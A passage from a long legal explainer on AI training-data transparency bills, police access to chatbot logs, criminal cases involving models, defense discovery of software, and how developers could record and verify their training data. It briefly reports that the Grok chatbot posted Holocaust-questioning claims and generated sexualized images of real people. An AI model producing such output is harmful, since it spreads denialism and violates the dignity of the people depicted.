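Rightsholders reply that a right is of little use if nobody can prove it was violated. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in a French law journal, argues that secrecy about training data defeats the right to a legal remedy. SGDL (2026), a French writers' society, says the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, found no legal obstacle to the bill.

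Maurel, who reported on the bill for the Assembly's committee, also hopes that it will push developers to buy licenses, which are rare outside the press. It probably would, but partly because developers couldn't disprove claims, so they might also pay for works they had never used.

### Trade secrets and cost

The proposals differ in how much they would make developers reveal. The TRAIN Act limits copyright owners to records of their own works and forbids them to share those records without permission. A list of one publisher's books reveals little about how a developer selects and mixes its data. The itemized list sought by the European Parliament would reveal far more. Its resolution says that merely identifying the content used isn't a trade secret, but it also asks that trade secrets be given due consideration when crawlers' records are involved. The French bill requires no disclosure,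 though a developer would usually have to open its data to a court-appointed expert to rebut the presumption.

Cost is a stronger objection to the TRAIN Act. Any copyright owner could request a subpoena, and the bill doesn't compensate the developer for the search. A court could punish a bad-faith request, but an owner whose belief was sincere could guess wrongly without penalty. The Office of Senator Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025) answers that the process follows one already used against internet piracy. In that process, however, the owner typically identifies an infringing file and asks who posted it, whereas under the TRAIN Act she would ask whether anyone had copied her work. A developer with a searchable index could answer thousands of these requests cheaply, but one without an index might have to scan hundreds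 of terabytes.

The European Parliament also wants providers to pay the reasonable legal costs of rightsholders who win. EU law already generally requires the losing side in an intellectual property case to pay such costs, so this would change less than it seems to.

Mistral and AFNUM, a French digital industry group, still opposed the French bill in November, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). The industry has warned that some models might be withdrawn from France if the bill passes, but Boero points out in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) that it hasn't named any.

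## How are trained models used in criminal investigations?

Criminal investigators mostly use records connected to a model rather than the model itself. Police and prosecutors regularly read what suspects typed into chatbots, and the rules for getting those records are fairly clear. They treat a model file as unlawful in itself much less often. No publicly known conviction appears to rest on a test of what data a developer used to train a model.

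### What the suspect typed

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data came from a child exploitation investigation. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) described it after a court in Maine unsealed the papers. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several dark web sites, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies. The agent didn't know his name, so the government asked OpenAI whose account the exchanges came from. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet and that the government has since arrested a suspect. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *United States v. Hoehner*.

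Gizmodo's *DHS asks OpenAI to unmask user behind ChatGPT prompts* points out that the prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the alleged crimes. They were useful because they were unusual. The replies were probably even better for identifying the account, because they are sampled randomly. If the tokens in a 200-token reply have a geometric mean probability of 0.7, the chance that someone else who typed the same prompt would get the same reply is about 1 in 10³¹. A match could still point to the wrong person if the administrator had copied the exchange from somebody else or shared his account.

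More often, investigators already know who the suspect is. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that the FBI used a warrant to get one suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They cited a picture of a burning forest that he had generated with ChatGPT months earlier. They also cited that he had asked it whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. The question is better evidence than the picture because it may show what he was worried about at the time, whereas many people generate pictures of fires.

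Telling a chatbot about a case is riskier than telling a lawyer. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege didn't cover documents that Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, had prepared with Claude and later given to his lawyers.

*ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 US cases in two years that used chatbot histories as evidence. Companies receive many more requests for user data than that. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* for late 2024 and late 2025 with newer ones from its *Trust & transparency*.

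| Period | Requests for content, such as prompts and replies | Requests for other account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Requests for content grew about elevenfold in 18 months, to 146, which is still very few for a company with over a billion weekly users. Anthropic received only two such requests in the second half of 2025. These figures exclude cases where police read the chats on a phone they had seized.

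### Warrants and subpoenas

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, governs what US investigators can get from an online service. They can get a customer's name, login times and means of payment with a subpoena. To read the content of messages, they in practice need a search warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

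Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and replies are both content, because courts have long treated search terms typed into websites as content. The government seems to agree, since the affidavit in the Maine case cites the relevant parts of the Act, though she admits that the agent may just have copied those citations from a template for email warrants. The companies' own policies also matter. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US police any content, while xAI's policy is vaguer and lists subpoenas among the acceptable forms of legal process.

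Investigators can have a provider preserve an account's data for 90 days, which they can extend, while they apply for a warrant. This doesn't bring back chats that the company has already deleted. If the suspect ran a downloaded model on his laptop, no company has a log, and police need a warrant to search the laptop.

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, might require a warrant even without the Act. But under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. The doctrine might apply to what users tell a chatbot. Judge Stein reasoned similarly about the 20 million ChatGPT logs.

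That reasoning now provides weaker justification for a police search. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they get a phone's location history from Google. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the majority compared this history to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on a company's servers. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) quotes the Court as calling the exposure of such data "the automatic price of conventional cell-phone usage."

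The Court didn't rule on chatbots in *Chatrie*, and a prosecutor could compare a prompt with a Google search, which Justice Samuel Alito's dissent puts squarely within the third-party doctrine. But *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) interprets the majority opinion as considering how sensitive the data is and whether the user shared it because she wanted the company to see or use it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast wants an answer, and she probably isn't writing for OpenAI's staff to read. Courts will therefore probably protect most chats.

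The harder question is how broad a warrant can be. *Chatrie* concerned a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify phones near a crime scene when police have no suspect. A reverse prompt warrant would make an AI company identify everyone who typed certain words. Suppose 5,000 people asked ChatGPT about a certain poison in the month before a murder. Even if the murderer was one of them, the warrant would expose 4,999 others. The Maine warrant avoided this problem because it described exchanges that only one account was likely to contain.

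The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was reasonable, so nobody yet knows what limits apply to reverse prompt warrants. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the account, which gives the company a reason to refuse a broad request. But Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list many. Before Google changed how it stored location data, geofence warrants had grown to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received.

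A federal grand jury, the group of citizens that decides whether to bring serious charges, can subpoena a company's files, probably including a model's weights. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a company that challenges a subpoena as irrelevant must show that there is "no reasonable possibility" the material will help the investigation. That is much harder than arguing that a request is disproportionate in civil discovery, though a judge can still cancel an oppressive subpoena. No grand jury subpoena for a model's weights appears to be public, but grand juries work in secret, so some may have been issued.

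The Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, is little help to a suspect whose chats police have obtained, because he typed them voluntarily. It may let him refuse to reveal the password to an encrypted laptop that holds a model, but state courts disagree about this. The protection doesn't extend to corporations, including AI companies.

### When the model itself is unlawful

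British law already made it a crime to create or possess indecent images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones. But someone could own a model adapted to produce such images without having any of them. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in 2025, addresses this with a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator". The term covers programs and electronic files made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years.

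This makes purpose the central issue. A general image generator isn't covered just because a user misused it, so prosecutors need evidence of why somebody built or changed the model. They might find it in training records, messages to buyers or the description someone shared with the file. A hash can also show that a seized file is identical to one police have already examined, without anyone running the model.

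Running a model to test whether it can produce unlawful images is a legal problem, because a successful test would create another one. British law has an exception for people who need to make such an image for a criminal investigation or criminal proceedings. In November 2025, the government also proposed letting approved developers and child protection groups test models before anyone is harmed. US federal law had no comparable general exception for private testers at that time, so an American expert who tested a model with good intentions could have been committing a crime.

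American prosecutors have so far concentrated on the images that models generate. In 2024, they charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to produce obscene images of minors, and cited text prompts recovered from his devices. Such prompts are strong evidence of intent because they make it hard for a defendant to claim that the software produced the images by accident.

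The Anderegg case also shows how American law differs from British law. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without real children, so prosecutors charged Anderegg under an obscenity law. In February 2025, the judge dismissed the possession charge because an older ruling protects people who keep obscene material privately at home. He let the production and distribution charges continue, and the government appealed the dismissal. A US law against merely possessing a model could face a similar challenge, at least if the model was not trained on images of real children.

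### Investigating the companies

Florida's investigation of OpenAI is the clearest example of a US state criminally investigating an AI developer. It began after a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors reviewed the chats between ChatGPT and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, and in April 2026 Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that they would investigate whether OpenAI was criminally responsible. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

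The office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and "internal training materials" on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on cooperation with the police. It also asked for organizational charts, a list of the employees who work on ChatGPT, and OpenAI's public statements about the shooting. "Training materials" almost certainly means instructions for staff. The office didn't ask for ChatGPT's weights, algorithms or training data.

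The choice makes sense given the legal theory. Florida treats a person who helps with a crime as equally guilty, but prosecutors generally have to prove that the helper intended the crime to happen. Policies and emails might show what employees knew or wanted, which model weights can't do. However, if the case depended on whether ChatGPT's replies to Ikner were typical, an expert would need the version Ikner used, along with its system prompt and filters.

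OpenAI denies responsibility (Fortune, 2026). The company says it found an account it believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to police without being asked (WPTV, *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*). The investigation was still open in September, when Uthmeier called for new laws against chatbot companies that abet crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). That might mean he doubts the existing law is enough. He is also suing OpenAI in a separate civil case. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) describes his latest request in that case.

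A subpoena from a state attorney general doesn't necessarily mean a criminal case. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served one on OpenAI in June 2026 for a coalition of 42 states. California later sent its own as part of a broader look at cybersecurity, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

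French investigators seem to have asked Elon Musk's social network X for its recommendation algorithm, the software that decides which posts people see. Paris prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of X in July 2025 over claims that someone had manipulated the algorithm. According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), X said it had refused the authorities' request for access to the algorithm and to real-time data on all user posts. X's account of the request doesn't mention the weights or training data of the AI model Grok.

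The investigation expanded to Grok after the chatbot wrote posts questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz and generated sexualized images of real people. Prosecutors searched X's French offices in February 2026 (PBS, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*) and summoned Musk for a voluntary interview, which he didn't attend. In May, investigating judges took over the case, and prosecutors asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). That step is not a finding of guilt. Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for that step in August (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

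The French allegations require different kinds of evidence. Many of Grok's posts and images were public, so investigators can prove what it produced without examining the model. An expert trying to prove that somebody manipulated the recommendation algorithm would want to compare versions from before and after the alleged change. Recommendation systems are often trained models, in which case the expert would need the weights as well as the code.

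### What the defense can see

A criminal defendant may also need access to a model if police used it to build the case against her. American criminal discovery is usually narrower than civil discovery. Prosecutors must disclose evidence favorable to the defendant that they or the police have, but a private vendor often holds the software.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the disclosure, under a protective order, of the source code for TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder, wanted his experts to read the code before the judge decided whether to admit the results. The vendor had offered only a restricted inspection of the roughly 170,000 lines, which would take one person about eight and a half working years to read at ten lines an hour. The court ruled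 for Pickett because he had explained specifically why his experts needed the code and the order could protect the vendor's secrets.

*State v. Arteaga* (2023) extended this reasoning to facial recognition, which relies on trained models. New York police had run a picture from a robbery through their system and reported Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. The same New Jersey court held that he was entitled to information about the search, including the system's error rates and any changes the police had made to the picture. Because the search had led the police to Arteaga, a weakness in it could cast doubt on the witnesses' choice, even if prosecutors never mentioned the software at trial.

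Other states don't have to follow these decisions. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction based on TrueAllele even though the defendant had never seen its source code. Source code would also be less useful to a defendant challenging a neural network than it was to Pickett, because the code may be short and most of the system's behavior depends on the weights. A defense expert would often learn more by running the system on faces whose identities she already knows.

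The Stored Communications Act is another obstacle for defendants, because it lets the government get chats with a warrant but gives defendants no equivalent. In *Facebook v. Wint* (2019), the highest court in Washington, DC held that the Act prevented a murder defendant from subpoenaing other people's messages from Facebook. The Act could also block a subpoena from a defendant who thinks the real culprit confessed to ChatGPT. If a case involves child sexual abuse images, federal law keeps them in the custody of the government or the court, so a defense expert has to examine them there. It is less clear whether that rule covers a model that can generate such images.

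### Why a membership inference result is not enough

Suppose a prosecutor accuses a developer of criminally copying *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*, the invented novel from earlier sections, and has little evidence besides a membership inference test. In the earlier example, where the test detected 10 percent of the works used in training, a positive result raised the probability of use from 10 percent to about 53 percent. That would barely be enough to prove use in a civil case, but a criminal jury would have to acquit.

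American courts refuse to express reasonable doubt as a number, but if a jury had to be 99 percent sure, the test would have to multiply the odds by 891. It could then wrongly flag only about one unused work in 8,900. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was that low, an expert would have to run the test on about 27,000 unused works that resemble the novel, without a false alarm. A planted marker picked from a million candidates could lower the false positive rate to one in a million.

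Even if it were certain that the developer used the book, the prosecutor would have to prove more. Criminal copyright infringement must be willful, and in a case like this one the prosecutor would typically also try to show that the developer copied the book for financial gain. The test can't show whether the copy was purchased or pirated, or what the engineers believed about the law. Download logs and internal messages are much better evidence of both.

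The same problem arises when the training data itself may have been illegal to possess. In late 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, the dataset of image links described earlier, included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. They identified the images by comparing files from the dataset with known images, without having to test a model. A developer who downloaded the dataset before then could have trained on such images without knowing it, and US law punishes only knowing possession.

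A civil suit against xAI makes a more serious allegation. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff claims that the company reuses Grok's unlawful images to train it further. Testing Grok would provide poor evidence for this, since an image generator can combine things it learned separately and so might produce such images without having trained on any. To prove the claim, a prosecutor would need xAI's training records and evidence of who knew what was in them.

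## What records should a developer keep?

A developer should keep a list of everything it trained each model on, with the source of each item, and the weights of every version it released. These records cost little to keep compared with the cost of training the model, and they would have resolved many of the questions in the cases so far. But keeping users' chats creates risks for people who have nothing to do with any lawsuit, and a small random sample is usually enough. No law in force in early December 2026 appears to require the full list of training material.

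### Seven records and their cost

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, divided into 15 billion documents. Cloud storage typically costs about two cents per gigabyte per month. At four bytes per token, the text takes up 60 terabytes, which costs about $14,400 a year to store. A list with a 32-byte hash of every document takes up only 480 gigabytes and costs about $115 a year.

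| Record | What it can prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each dataset, with dates, terms and receipts | Whether the developer bought, licensed, scraped or pirated a work | Staff time when collecting the data; often impossible to reconstruct later |
| Hash of every document | Whether an identical file was in the collection, even after deletion | About $115 a year |
| Data used for each checkpoint, in order | Which models learned from a work | Little, if the training software writes the list |
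| Filters, with the hashes of what they removed | That a work the developer collected never reached the model | Little |
| Deletions, with dates, reasons and who approved them | Whether a deletion was routine | A few minutes each |
| Internal memorization tests, including failures | How much of the tested works the weights hold | Computing time, and results that may help a plaintiff |
| Each version as served, with its system prompt and filters | What users could have received on a given day | About $84 a year for the weights; little for the rest |

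Receipts have become more important since *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which Judge Alsup held that Anthropic could buy print books, scan them and destroy the originals because each scan replaced a print copy. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction* argues that he was wrong and complains that other developers have adopted the practice. Any developer relying on the ruling should keep records showing that it bought each book and destroyed it after scanning.

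A developer should also record which data went into each model. IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* reports that the proposed settlement would have Anthropic certify that it never used the pirated libraries in any commercially released model. A company can responsibly certify that only if it knows what data each model was trained on. A dated note explaining why OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2 might also have shortened the argument over its reasons.

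Changing one comma in a document changes the hash of the whole document. If the novelist who wrote *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*, the invented novel from earlier sections, hashed her e-book and found no match, the developer might still have used a copy with different formatting. To make a better list, the developer could convert the text to lowercase, remove punctuation, and hash every consecutive block of 50 tokens. An expert could then slide a 50-token window through the novel and look for matches. With eight-byte hashes, the list would take up 2.4 terabytes and cost about $580 a year to store.

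### Making the records hard to fake

After being sued, a developer could write a list of training data that leaves out anything incriminating. It can show that the list wasn't written after the fact by depositing a hash of it with a third party before training starts. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains why a hash of the finished model isn't enough and why the developer has to commit itself in advance. But a developer could deposit one list and train on something else, so an outsider also needs a way to check that the weights came from training on the listed data.

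Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a procedure for doing this a "proof of training data". Their version works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a random number and hashes the result. This gives a seed, which fixes both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
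3. A trusted verifier receives the data, the training code and the checkpoints, and recomputes the seed.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the documents the model had supposedly just seen. Models briefly overfit to recent data, so an invented checkpoint should fail.
5. The verifier picks some segments of the run, retrains from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

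The first step stops a developer from choosing the data afterwards to fit the weights. If the developer replaced a pirated book in the list with a licensed one, the seed would change, which would change the order of all 15 billion documents. The saved checkpoints would then no longer match.

In the last step, the verifier can't expect identical weights, because computers round slightly differently from run to run. If the segment starts at *W*₀, the developer's checkpoint is *W*₁ and the verifier gets *V*, then

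error = distance(V, W₁) / average of distance(V, W₀) and distance(W₁, W₀)

A small error means that the listed data takes the model almost exactly where the developer said it went.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 model, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Their new tests used 1 percent of the data and would add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining. The tests detected invented checkpoints and a record stitched together from two different runs. They couldn't detect data that the developer had secretly added, because a verifier can't test for documents she doesn't know about. Retraining revealed the added data, even when it was computer code that made up only 5 percent of one segment.

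Checkpoints for retraining are large because they also have to include the training algorithm's running averages. In the example above, each takes up about 2.1 terabytes, so keeping 1,000 would cost half a million dollars a year. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a cheaper method. After each pass through the data, the developer combines the hashes of its checkpoints into a single hash, publishes it, and then keeps only the segments drawn for checking. Developers of large language models often train on most of their data only once, so they would need to do this at shorter intervals.

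*SciCheck* combines the hashes with a Merkle tree, in which software hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. The same structure can protect trade secrets, because a developer could prove that a document was on its list without revealing the whole list. With 15 billion documents, it would have to reveal only 34 other hashes, about a kilobyte in all. If the list was sorted, the developer could also prove that a hash was missing by revealing the two hashes it would have fallen between.

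*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to reduce the storage needed for another kind of record, the calculations inside the network during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an 80-layer model for 100,000 steps would produce eight million records if the developer saved every layer at every step. Grouping these into blocks of ten layers by 100 steps reduces them to 8,000 blocks. The developer saves only what passes between blocks, and a verifier can recalculate the rest.

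*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks a training run as it happens. The software signs a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and, in the paper's main tests, re-runs about 1 percent of steps, chosen at random. The resulting certificate lets an outsider check whether the developer used a particular text. With a model of two billion weights, training took up to 19 percent longer and used up to 11 percent more memory, which would be expensive on a $100 million training run. The method also relies on the developer being unable to forge or alter the recording software, even though it runs on the developer's own machines and a company facing a billion-dollar claim would have a strong reason to try.

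### One novel is too small to catch

If a verifier re-runs a random 1 percent of steps and the developer hid data in *k* of them, then

chance of missing all of it = 0.99ᵏ

*The Lock-Keeper's Winter* has about 120,000 tokens. Even the GPT-2 experiment used about 490,000 tokens per step, so a developer could hide the novel in one step and have a 99 percent chance of escaping the check. A shadow library is much harder to hide. A hundred thousand novels of that length total 12 billion tokens, which would fill 3,000 steps of four million tokens each. The chance that the check would miss all of those steps is less than one in ten trillion.

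Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations", because small additions of data can go undetected. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its own training material. The verifier needs suitable hardware and has to see nearly everything the developer wants to keep secret. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show where the data came from, since a pirated e-book and a purchased one can have the same hash.

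Most known disputes have been about data that was missing or hard to search, and few have accused the developer of forging it. For most developers, a searchable list of the data with a dated hash would therefore be more useful than a full proof. Retraining is worth the money when someone has a specific reason to think the list is false.

### What the law already requires

| Law | Start date | Duty concerning training data | Would it reveal one novel? |
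|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | Public summary, plus documentation for regulators | Rarely |
| California AB 2013 | January 2026 | Public summary of the datasets | Rarely |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None | No |

In the EU, developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have two more years to publish a summary, according to Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first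 formal requests for information on 24 August.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum that developers must disclose publicly about their training data. For scraped websites, most developers need to name only the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of text collected, so a pirate site might appear on the list. The documentation for regulators also covers where the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after a model's release. The EU's AI Act gives claimants no right to see it, but an American plaintiff could ask for it in discovery.

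AB 2013 applies to generative systems released since 2022. Developers have to publish the sources or owners of their datasets, when they collected the data, whether any of it is under copyright and whether they bought or licensed it. The law sets no penalty of its own, and it requires only a "high-level summary", so developers can be vague. It may still help plaintiffs, because they can use a developer's published statement against it. If a company reports that it licensed its books and discovery reveals copies from a shadow library, authors suing the company can show the jury the statement alongside that evidence.

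The other three laws are about severe safety risks, so they require the largest developers to produce documents such as safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 53's one retention rule requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. The Illinois audits could make safety records more reliable, but an auditor could approve a company's safety practices without looking at who owned its training data. None of the five laws appears to require a developer to keep its training data, old weights or chat logs.

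### How long to keep chats

The best argument for deleting chats quickly is that nobody can leak, subpoena or sell a chat that no longer exists. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a company that keeps every chat puts all of them at risk for the sake of a few lawsuits. European law also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A lawsuit can override a user's choice to delete chats. The May 2025 preservation order against OpenAI covered even data that users had a legal right to have erased, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

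The argument for keeping chats is that they are often the only record of what a product did to someone. A US copyright owner generally has three years to sue, which many courts count from when she discovered the copying, so the relevant chats may be old by the time she sues. The argument is stronger when the harm is more serious. If a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, his parents may have no other way to find out what it told him. A developer may need the logs too, as OpenAI does to support its claim that ChatGPT almost never copies articles.

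A random sample of conversations can satisfy both sides when the question is how often a model copies text. Suppose a developer keeps one million random conversations a month, removes the names and deletes the rest on its normal schedule. After two years it would have 24 million, more than the sample in the OpenAI case, and nobody could accuse it of choosing them to suit its defense. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) lists timestamps, the model used and request IDs among the details that litigants may want. The developer should also record whether the system retrieved anything. When users delete chats, the developer could run its regurgitation filter on them before erasing them and keep only the number of matches.

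A sample won't help the parents, who need one particular conversation. The developer should preserve a user's whole history when it learns of a death or serious injury, and let users download their own chats. Targeted preservation also fits the later rulings in the OpenAI case, which Arnold & Porter interpret as rejecting a duty to keep all AI data indefinitely.

### Candor, and the temptation not to know

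Engineers who expect a jury to read their messages may stop writing down problems. Anthropic's internal report on memorization was useful to the music publishers, but presumably it had helped the company's engineers first. A company can reasonably delete casual messages after a few months, and the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that businesses commonly have document retention policies partly to keep information from others.

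This defense weakens sharply once a company expects a lawsuit. Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and in 2023 a federal judge found that it had failed to preserve them for an antitrust case by Epic Games. He let the jury infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case, and Epic won. Developers would do better to delete gossip on a schedule and keep short, factual records of decisions.

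Memorization tests create a harder problem because they can leave a developer worse off in court than not testing. If a developer finds that its model has memorized a novel and releases the model anyway, the novelist can use the test results as evidence of willful infringement and seek higher damages. A developer that never tested can say it didn't know. The evidence rule that limits the use of later repairs to prove fault generally doesn't cover the investigation that led to them.

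Ignorance isn't a reliable defense, though. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Memorization is now so well documented that a large developer can hardly claim to be surprised by it. But never testing a model for memorization is different from avoiding confirmation of a specific suspected case, and the law still gives a cautious company some reason not to test. Lawmakers could change that by requiring tests, or by reducing damages for developers that test for memorization and fix what they find.

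### Keeping retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its models' weights, including those of models it uses heavily inside the company. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models and the possible interests of the models themselves. The weights would also be useful in court, because an expert could run an extraction test on a model that customers had stopped using years earlier.

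Anthropic's promise doesn't cover everything an expert might want, such as old system prompts and filters, or checkpoints saved partway through training. It also lasts only as long as the company does. A developer could deposit a sealed copy of a model with an archive, but the archive would then have to protect a file that many people would like to steal.

### When the company fails

A developer that goes bankrupt may try to sell these records. Character.AI, which let users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its models, training datasets and users' conversations up for sale. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected that nothing in the proposed deal would make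 the buyer follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the opening bid depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users.

On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer is not a data buyer, because it will keep the service running. Adults' chat histories will transfer to the new owner, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

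Excluding the minors' data from the sale protects their privacy, but it doesn't remove what the models have already learned from it. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of the source of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied.

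Those records could determine which models a regulator orders destroyed. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy any models built with data from children under 13 in their weight-loss program. If a regulator sought the same from Character.AI's buyer, good records would show which models were built with such data. Without them, the regulator might have to choose between ordering all the models destroyed and leaving them all in use.

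It is unclear what will happen to the bankrupt company's data. If the company deletes it, families and regulators may lose their best evidence. If nobody is paid to look after it, it may leak. The court could give it to a neutral custodian paid from the sale price.
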